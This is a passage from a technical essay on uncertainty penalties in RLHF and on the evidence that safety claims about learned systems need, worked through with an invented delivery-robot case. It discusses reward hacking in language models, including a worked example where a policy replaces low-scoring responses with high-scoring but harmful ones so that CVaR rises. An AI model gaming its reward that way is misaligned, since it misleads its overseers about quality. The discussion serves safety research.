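They ran such a check by using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small language model. Choosing by the plain average of the scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and adding a penalty for uncertainty gave one for 13. None of the rules for combining scores was clearly better than the plain average. Averaging all five models still did modestly better than using single models, and it overstated quality less. In a separate audit, four models reduced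 the error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would.

The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit from the penalty. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the test covers one task and one generator, and that results for the largest current models are unknown.

### CVaR over sampled responses

CVaR-based fine-tuning uses a different distribution. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes an existing reward model and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of the returns that model assigns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average over the worst fraction α of sampled responses. The spread therefore comes from differences among prompts and responses, all scored by the same reward model. It does not measure disagreement among raters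 or ignorance about the reward.

This objective can reduce rare bad responses if the reward model gives them low scores. A successful reward hack gets a high score, so it falls outside the tail that CVaR averages. Suppose 90 of 100 responses score 8 and the other ten score −5, which gives a CVaR of −5 at α = 0.1. If the policy replaces those ten with responses that score 9 but have a true value of −20, the CVaR rises to 8 even though the policy has become more harmful.

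### One penalty for different kinds of variance

Recent work often uses the same methods for these kinds of variance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a survey and comparison of methods, classes the variance predicted by one reward model as aleatoric and the variance across an ensemble as epistemic. But it lists methods based on each among those that penalise uncertain rewards to prevent reward hacking.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) expresses several of these penalties with one formula, the entropic risk of a distribution of scores. The formula gives the average score at one extreme and the lowest score at the other, and it matches the variance penalty exactly only when the scores are normally distributed.

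The formula accepts any distribution of scores, so a developer can't tell from it whether the variance comes from raters or from ignorance. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) separately estimates model ignorance from ensemble disagreement and human disagreement from variability among annotators, then uses both to discount the reward. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than its baselines. Its tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, so they provide little evidence about language models.

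Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour, another common precaution, can make reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model at three levels of conservatism, then optimised each version against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest level to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest, and the reward models' disagreement rose too.

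This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering alone can't support the reported significance level below 0.05. The gap between predicted and true reward was also negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means the predicted reward had risen less than the true one.

A penalty can also measure unfamiliarity directly, rather than through disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of the policy's responses before reinforcement learning, relative to how much those features normally vary. If a feature normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 6 is three standard deviations away. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise subtracts a penalty meant to be small for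 typical responses and large for atypical ones.

Such a penalty could catch an error that all the reward models share, provided the responses look unusual. A summary twice the normal length might look unusual, but a single answer in list format probably wouldn't, since 8% of the answers in the training data were already lists. A developer would have to compare whole batches of responses to notice that half of all answers had become lists.

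## Evidence a safety claim would need for each kind of uncertainty

A safety claim about a robot, a grid controller or a chatbot needs a named harm, a limit on how often it occurs, the conditions under which the limit holds, and evidence. Chance, ignorance, distribution shift and misspecification each need separate evidence, because a test can be convincing about one and irrelevant to the others.

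### From a weak claim to a testable one

In this invented example, a company wants to deliver parcels in one town with 40-kilogram robots that travel along the pavement at up to 1.5 metres per second. It claims the robots are safe even in unfamiliar conditions because they maximise CVaR at α = 0.01, stop when their critics disagree, and made 1,000 test deliveries without a collision.

All three reasons could be true without supporting the claim. The CVaR setting describes how the robots weigh outcomes already in their nominal model. The company hasn't measured how often the critics agree in dangerous conditions. The test deliveries are evidence only about conditions like those of the test, which the company doesn't state.

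A testable claim has the form "under conditions C, the policy causes harm H in at most a fraction ε of runs, with confidence 1 − δ". For the robots, H could be hitting a person while moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. A bumper switch and a wheel sensor can record that, whereas people may disagree about whether brushing against a coat is a collision. C should list things the operator can check, such as the streets, hours, temperature and load. "Normal conditions" is too vague, since anyone could decide after an accident that conditions had not been normal.

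Safety engineers already work with claims of this kind. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Developers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build such an argument for a machine-learned component. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because the sensors or software can't cope with a situation. The car that creeps forward among unseen cyclists poses such a hazard. In a safety case, a CVaR objective would be a design choice, and the developer would still need evidence of its effect.

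### Chance: counting clean runs

The simplest evidence about chance is a set of fresh runs under the stated conditions. If the true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so n clean runs support a rate of at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The company's 1,000 clean deliveries therefore support a rate of at most about 0.3%, as would a clean record in the 1,000-episode tests of Hoel and colleagues' truck. If the company makes 2,000 deliveries a week, a 0.3% rate would mean about six collisions a week.

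Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Because injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, the same test would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

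These are minimum figures, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is lower. A larger fleet of 2,500 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six months. But the company running them will probably update the software during those months, and the miles are direct evidence only about the version that drove them.

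The number of test miles needed also depends on the benchmark and the confidence level. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by the researcher Koopman that unimpaired drivers cover perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Matching that would take about 600 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough to match the average death rate, so a claim that omits its confidence level can look more than four times as strong as it is.

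The rule of three also requires independent runs. If the company makes its 1,000 deliveries on ten days, and the danger depends on the day's weather, it has sampled the weather only ten times. Ten clean days can't rule out a dangerous kind of weather that occurs one day in four.

The company also has to choose its policy before the test. Suppose it trains 20 policies whose true collision rate is just above 0.3%, and tests each one on 1,000 deliveries. Each policy has a 5% chance of having no collisions, so there is a 64% chance that at least one policy has none. If the company picks that policy and reports only its record, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The company would have to test the chosen policy again on new deliveries.

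### Why a tail average needs more data than a rate

With 10,000 runs, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average of the worst 100 returns. The other 9,900 runs only help locate where the tail begins. If one of the 100 had been −1,000 instead of −100, the estimate would fall by 9.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds on the true CVaR that hold with a chosen confidence. One of them rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of a return at or below any level exceeds the observed share by at most

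√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

To get a lower bound on CVaR, one moves this much probability from the best returns to the worst possible return and computes the CVaR of the result.

With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the amount is 1.22 percentage points. This is more than the whole 1% tail, so at α = 0.01 the bound equals the worst possible return, and raising it above that value would take about 15,000 runs. At α = 0.1, the same 10,000 runs give a more useful bound. In the earlier example, where 1% of runs crash with a return of −100 and the rest return 10, the estimated CVaR is −1 and the bound is about −14.5.

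Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their bounds were significantly tighter than an earlier bound by Brown in most of their tests. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) calls their results very sharp in practice but says the dependence on α is not the best possible. This matters because people who care about rare disasters tend to choose a small α.

These bounds need a known worst return. For returns with heavy tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) instead assumes a limit on one of the distribution's moments, which are averages of powers of the return, and cuts off extreme values before estimating. Both approaches require someone to supply a limit on the extremes that the runs can't confirm.

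The company can get a tighter bound by counting a named harm, such as crashes. If 100 of 10,000 runs crash, the standard upper limit on the crash chance is about 1.2%. If the only possible returns are −100 and 10, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is then no lower than about −3, compared with −14.5 from the general bound. This is a practical reason to state the safety claim as a rate and to use CVaR only for training, if at all.

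### Borrowed data

Test deliveries are slow, so the company may want to reuse records from an older policy. It can weight each recorded run by how much more often the new policy would produce it. Suppose a route crosses three driveways, and the old policy waited nine times in ten at each one, while the new policy never waits. Only one recorded delivery in 1,000 crossed all three without waiting, so each of these gets a weight of 1,000. Out of 10,000 records, only about ten show what the new policy would do over the whole route, and ten clean runs can't exclude a harm rate of 25%. If the old policy had always waited, the records would give no estimate of the new policy's harm rate.

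The company can run a simulator as many times as it likes, but the simulated returns may differ from real ones. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how to bound the CVaR of one random quantity using a second, given a limit on how far their distributions differ. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds are a special case. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives bounds that require only that limit and samples of the second quantity.

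Suppose the simulated robots never crash, and the real and simulated probabilities of a return at or below any level differ by at most 1 percentage point. The real chance of a crash could then be as high as 1%. With the same returns as before, the simulated CVaR is 10, but the real CVaR could be as low as −1 at α = 0.1 and −100 at α = 0.01.

All of this depends on the limit of 1 point. Establishing that limit with the same inequality would take about 15,000 clean real deliveries, so the simulator would save very little. A stand-in is more useful when somebody can calculate the discrepancy. For example, the 2025 paper's simulations used a truncated normal distribution in place of a more complicated mixture.

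### Ignorance: do the models include the truth?

Agents that allow for ignorance use several models, such as an ensemble or a credal set. A safety claim that relies on these models needs evidence that they include the truth as often as their designers state.

Löhr and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this of their credal sets. By Wilks' theorem, −2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the true model's likelihood to the best model's has a chi-squared distribution, under regularity conditions and with plenty of data, so the credal set is a confidence region. The 15% cut-off they used for the driving grid corresponds to about 95% confidence with one unknown probability, 85% with two, and about 4% with ten.

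A rare hazard can violate the theorem's conditions even with one unknown. After n clean passes over a cell, the 15% rule allows crash chances up to about 1.9/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. If the true crash chance is just above 1.9/n, the record will be clean 15% of the time, and the credal set will then exclude the true chance. For this hazard, the set contains the true chance at most 85% of the time, rather than the nominal 95%.

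Neural networks add another difficulty, because the amount of evidence depends on how the designer measures similarity. To judge a new case, Löhr and colleagues weight each training example between 0 and 1 by its similarity to that case, and treat the sum of the weights as the amount of evidence. Twenty examples with a weight of 0.5 count as ten. If a designer chose a broader measure that raised the weights to 0.9, the same examples would count as 18, and the radius of the set would shrink by 44% without any new data. The theorem doesn't help the designer choose between the two measures.

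The company would therefore have to measure coverage, the share of cases in which the models' range includes the actual near-miss rate. It could train its models on some streets and hold out others. For each held-out street, it would write down the range of rates its models allow, then make enough deliveries there to measure the actual rate. If the actual rate falls within the range on 59 randomly chosen held-out streets in a row, this supports coverage of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For coverage of at least 90% with the same confidence, 29 streets are enough.

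The sample size here is the number of streets. A thousand more deliveries on one street only improve the measurement of that street. Likewise, Choi and colleagues tested their robot for 500 episodes in 50 new layouts, so their sample size for any claim about new layouts was 50.

If critic disagreement reflects a lack of data, it should also shrink as data accumulate and be larger in states far from the data. In familiar states, the standard deviation across the critics should roughly halve each time the company quadruples the data. Variation under dropout failed this test in Osband and colleagues' example. To test whether disagreement is larger far from the data, the company can remove one street from the data and retrain, with a control trained on an equal number of deliveries from all streets, as Hou and colleagues did with regions of their recorded data. Critics could pass both tests and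 still share an error, so these tests don't replace the coverage check.

### Distribution shift: missed alarms and failed fallbacks

Tests on held-out streets in July provide no evidence about safety on ice. To support a safety claim under distribution shift, the company needs to list specific changes in conditions with a range of sizes for each, measure how often the alarm misses each change, and test what happens after the alarm goes off.

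Prashant and colleagues used a list of this kind. For a cart balancing a pole, they varied gravity from 0.1 to 50 (training value 10), the cart's mass from 0.1 to 10 (training value 1), and the pole's length and mass. But they pooled the results, so one score covers both drastic and trivial changes. They ran 500 episodes per task with altered physics. If these were divided evenly among four parameters and five sizes of change, each combination would get 25 episodes. Even if the alarm went off in all 25, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

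They also ended an episode when the alarm went off. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works. Prashant and colleagues report that training the detector on states two steps apart makes it more accurate but slower to react. A designer can't choose between accuracy and speed without knowing how much time the fallback needs.

The alarm and the fallback together determine the residual risk, the harm that remains with both in place. For each shift i, let p_i be the share of runs in which it occurs, m_i the alarm's miss rate, h_i the chance of harm if the alarm misses it, and f_i the chance that the fallback fails and harm follows after an alarm. If at most one shift occurs per run,

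residual risk from listed shifts = Σ p_i m_i h_i + Σ p_i (1 − m_i) f_i

The first sum covers missed shifts, and the second covers alarms where the fallback fails, including alarms that come too late for it to work.

The values below are invented, and the last two columns give the expected number of harmful collisions per 100,000 deliveries.

| Shift | Share of deliveries | Miss rate | Harm if missed | Harm after an alarm | Collisions from misses | Collisions after alarms |
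|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 4% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 80 | 32 |
| Worn brake | 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 45 | 2.5 |
| Dirty camera | 1% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 4 | 4.9 |

The total is about 168, or one collision in roughly 600 deliveries. A worn brake is an eighth as common as ice but causes more than two fifths as many collisions, because the alarm rarely detects it. Even a perfect alarm for ice would only reduce collisions on ice from 112 to 40, because the robots' fallback is to stop, which is difficult on ice.

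Limits on operation help much more in this example. Suppose the company suspends deliveries below 3 °C, so that only 0.02% of them meet ice, and tests the brake before each trip, so that only 0.01% start with a worn brake. The total falls from 168 to about 10 with the same policy, alarm and fallback. Familiar conditions add their own term, which includes the effects of false alarms, because a robot that stops needlessly in the middle of a crossing can also cause harm.

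Zhang's tests of the grid controller come close to measuring this kind of residual risk. In one test, Zhang ranked episodes by critic disagreement and handed a growing share of them to the fallback, starting with those where disagreement was highest. The results include the probability that an episode's constraint cost exceeds fixed levels, such as 1,887, the median cost under the learned policy alone. They therefore provide both a threshold for harm and the rate at which it is exceeded, as a safety claim requires. However, Zhang's miss tolerance applies only to states in which the learned policy's shortfall was at least three times the acceptable level, so it doesn't limit how often the alarm misses milder harm.

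These tests also don't cover a weakness in the grid's fallback. At each time step, the fallback chooses settings for that step that satisfy the limits in a model of the network. If ageing cables have changed the real network, the fallback may rely on the same outdated physics as the learned policy. For that shift, f_i could be high even if the alarm worked perfectly.

### Misspecification: evidence from outside the models

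A list of shifts includes only the ones somebody thought of, and no statistic computed from the training data and the models can show that the list is complete.

Suppose the company's pedestrian models come from recordings made before there were any robots in the town, and all of them assume that people walk on as if the robot weren't there. That assumption is true in one possible town, while in another, children run up to the robots. The recordings could be identical in both towns. The trained models would then be identical too, as would every number computed from them, including the CVaR, return spread, critic disagreement and credal set width. A rule based on these numbers would give the same answer in both towns, although the robots are much more dangerous in the second.

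New deliveries help where more recordings of the same kind don't, because the company can compare the models' predictions with outcomes. If the models predict that somebody will step into a robot's path once in 500 deliveries, and it happens 12 times in the first 1,000, the models are wrong. A good match is less conclusive, because it supports the models only for the streets and season in which the company made the comparison.

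Brookings describes a fatal crash near Phoenix in 2018, when an Uber car that was driving itself hit a woman who was crossing a highway on foot with her bicycle. The accident report found that the car's perception system labeled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Even with the last label, the system couldn't predict where she was heading, and the car's backup, its automatic brakes, was switched off. A brake that responded to any obstacle might have helped, because it wouldn't have depended on how the system classified her.

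The company could add such an independent safety layer, for example a laser scanner that stops the robot when anything is directly ahead. A robot that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs less than 40 centimetres to stop from full speed. A speed limit also works regardless of what the policy has learned about children. Reducing the robot's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 45 joules to 5.

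The company would also need evidence that its layers fail independently. Suppose the policy and the scanner each fail to prevent a collision in one out of 1,000 dangerous encounters. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter out of a million. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain that blinds both the camera and the scanner, both fail in about one encounter out of 10,000.

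In adversarial tests, people try to make the robot fail, for example by running at it, crouching in front of it, or pushing a bicycle across its path. A single collision reveals a hazard that the company can add to its list. A hundred tests without a collision are encouraging, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them because the testers' choices aren't a random sample of what happens on the pavement.

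Monitoring after launch can catch problems that all these methods missed, though sometimes only after somebody is hurt. The company should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. Suppose it claims at most one collision per 1,000 deliveries. If that is true, the probability of four or more collisions in the first 1,000 deliveries is at most about 2%, so that many would be a good reason to suspend the service. Near misses happen more often than collisions, so they can give an earlier warning.

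### The robots' claim, rewritten

The company can now justifiably claim, with 95% confidence, that a robot hits a person while moving faster than 0.5 metres per second in at most one delivery in 1,000. The claim covers deliveries on the town's mapped streets, in daylight, at 3 °C or above, with a load of at most 10 kilograms. It assumes that the allowance in the last row below is large enough. It lapses if the software changes, or if the company's logs record more ice, worn brakes or dirty cameras than the limits in the table.

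| Source of harm | Evidence | Upper limit on collisions per 100,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 10,000 fresh deliveries, no harm | 37 |
| Dirty camera, in at most 1% of deliveries | 400 staged trials with alarm and fallback, harm in 4 | 25 |
| Ice, in at most 0.02% | No trials, harm assumed to be certain | 20 |
| Worn brake, in at most 0.01% | No trials, harm assumed to be certain | 10 |
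| Anything not listed | Safety layers, adversarial tests, monitoring | 8 (an allowance) |

The rows add up to 100 per 100,000, or one in 1,000. The first two limits come from samples, and the company calculated each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence. For clean runs, the higher confidence level changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The trials with a dirty camera tested the alarm and the fallback together, so one limit covers both missed shifts and failed fallbacks.

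The last row has the weakest support because no sample backs its assumption that everything missing from the list causes harm in fewer than one delivery in 12,500. But anyone who doubts the claim can see where it relies on that assumption and how much.

CVaR doesn't appear in the claim. Risk-averse training may explain why the 10,000 deliveries were clean, but an agent that maximised its average return and had the same record would support the same claim. The limit may also be too high to accept. At 2,000 deliveries a week it allows two collisions a week, and a town council could reasonably refuse permission even though the claim is sound.

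### Does this standard cost too much?

A small company might object that it can't afford 10,000 supervised deliveries, and that even large companies can't collect enough data on road deaths before launch. The second point is largely correct. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They recommend adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, and expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

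But the evidence needed depends on how much the company claims. If it wanted to keep running in winter, with ice on 4% of deliveries, and still hold collisions on ice to 20 per 100,000 deliveries overall, it would have to show that at most 0.5% of icy deliveries end in a collision. At 97.5% confidence, that takes about 740 trials on ice without a collision, and its robots would almost certainly fail because their true collision rate on ice is 2.8%. If the company gives up deliveries below 3 °C, it can replace those trials with a thermometer and a log of the ice its robots meet. It needs the log because ice can linger in the shade on warmer days.

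A company can also limit the number of deliveries. Suppose it runs a pilot of 500 deliveries, each with an attendant who can stop the robot. About 900 test runs without a collision would support a collision rate of at most one in 300 deliveries, which means at most 1.7 expected collisions in the pilot, even if the attendants never intervened. The pilot then provides evidence for a broader claim, as long as the software stays the same and the company counts every collision that an attendant prevented as a failure. Kalra and Paddock propose similar regulation, designed from the outset to generate knowledge through pilot studies and to change in response to it.

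The easiest option may be to limit the robots' speed mechanically. If a governor on the motor holds them to 0.5 metres per second, they can't hit anyone faster than that while it works. The safety claim then depends mainly on how often the governor fails and whether a robot can roll downhill faster than the limit. Engineers can test the governor on a bench and the robot on a ramp thousands of times. Deliveries would take up to three times as long. To run the robots faster, the company would need to collect evidence that the higher speed is safe.
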